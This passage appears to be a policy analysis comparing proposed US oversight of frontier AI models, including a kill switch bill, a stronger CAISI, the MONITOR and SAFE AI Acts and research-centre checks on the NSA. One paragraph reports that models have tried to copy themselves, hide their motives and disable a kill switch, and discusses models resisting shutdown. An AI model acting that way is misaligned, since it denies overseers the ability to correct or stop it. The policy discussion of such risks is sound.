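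The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, presents the bill partly as a response to events in June, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

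But the emergency power requires an incident, so it would apply more readily to a model that had started attacking hospitals than to Fable, whose jailbreak caused no reported harm. It would also be of little use against an open model running on thousands of private computers.

A capable model might resist being switched off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. This makes a shutdown less reliable, but it is also a reason to require developers to prepare for one, because a company that must keep a working switch has to test it against a model that resists.

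### A stronger CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI on a permanent legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that some members wanted to authorise more, but a House procedural rule prevented it. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed $100 million in an earlier draft bill.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would not require companies to give CAISI their models, or require officials to act on its results. But a permanent legal basis might help CAISI recruit.

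The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State or Defense Department instead, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department could offer nuclear knowledge and supercomputers. Moving CAISI to the Defense Department would bring it closer to military expertise, but the NSA is also in that department, and the government would lose a separate civilian opinion.

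Two stronger proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
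- Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even within the company. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but until the evaluators started work, he might have to use those powers without their findings.

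The White House has adopted one element of these bills without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Research centres that check the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a smaller change in October 2026. The NSA would still decide which models are covered frontier models, but federally funded research centres would independently assess the standards it uses. The candidates include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by two non-profits, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

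These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure facilities, so their staff could examine classified tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

An extra assessor takes time and money, but the federation says this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, staff and facilities. Those contracts make the centres less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was faulty. Sending the centres' findings to Congress as well as the NSA would reduce this problem. The proposal would not give the centres power over a release, and it has not been put into effect.

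### Would a gatekeeper abuse its power?

Loesel, who prefers voluntary tests at CAISI under existing law, believes that any power to approve models will eventually be abused, because later administrations will inherit it.

Events since Loesel wrote in May support his fear of arbitrary power but weaken the case for leaving the law alone. In June, the government took Fable off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although Congress had created no licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Voluntary testing would leave in place the export-control power that the government used to issue the June order, so Congress would have to limit that power to create the system Loesel wants.

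Delaying a model's release can also hurt the people a regulator means to protect. A regulator that held back Larch, the hypothetical model, would keep it from defenders such as waterworks as well as from criminals, who might soon find an open model that was nearly as good. The 90-day review in the 2024 bill would therefore hurt defenders more than the 30-day review in Trump's order.

A well-designed emergency power could reduce this harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could apply only to certain users or purposes, so the Secretary could block public access to Larch but let pump makers and waterworks keep using it. Officials would again need advice from specialists to know which defenders could use the model safely. Deadlines, published reasons and appeals make the power harder to abuse, though a determined administration could still invoke a different law.

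The table compares the British and EU bodies with the main American proposals. It uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Design | Subject expertise | Access to secrets | Power over companies | Independence | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Large technical staff | Through intelligence and defence partners | None | Needs companies' goodwill | Publishes many results |
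| EU AI Office | Own staff and outside experts | Depends on member states | Can inspect, restrict and fine | Not dependent on companies' consent | Public law, appeals to EU courts |
| 2024 review office | Staff lent by eight agencies | Through those agencies | Could ban a release | Developers run the tests | Yearly figures for Congress |
| Energy Department programme | National laboratories | Strong, especially on nuclear weapons | Compulsory tests, but no ban based on results | Government runs the tests | Reports to Congress, classified tests |
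| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | No duty to consult security agencies | Emergency orders | Developers choose their auditors | Published final orders, court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Apparently CISA | Through the Director of National Intelligence | Can order a shutdown after an incident | Government decides | Incident reports |
| Stronger CAISI | Existing testers, more money | Borrowed from other agencies | None | Same department as BIS | Depends on permission to publish |
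| Research centres checking the NSA | Technical staff at the centres | Strong | None; agencies decide | Free of developers, but paid by Defense | Published criteria for trusted partners |
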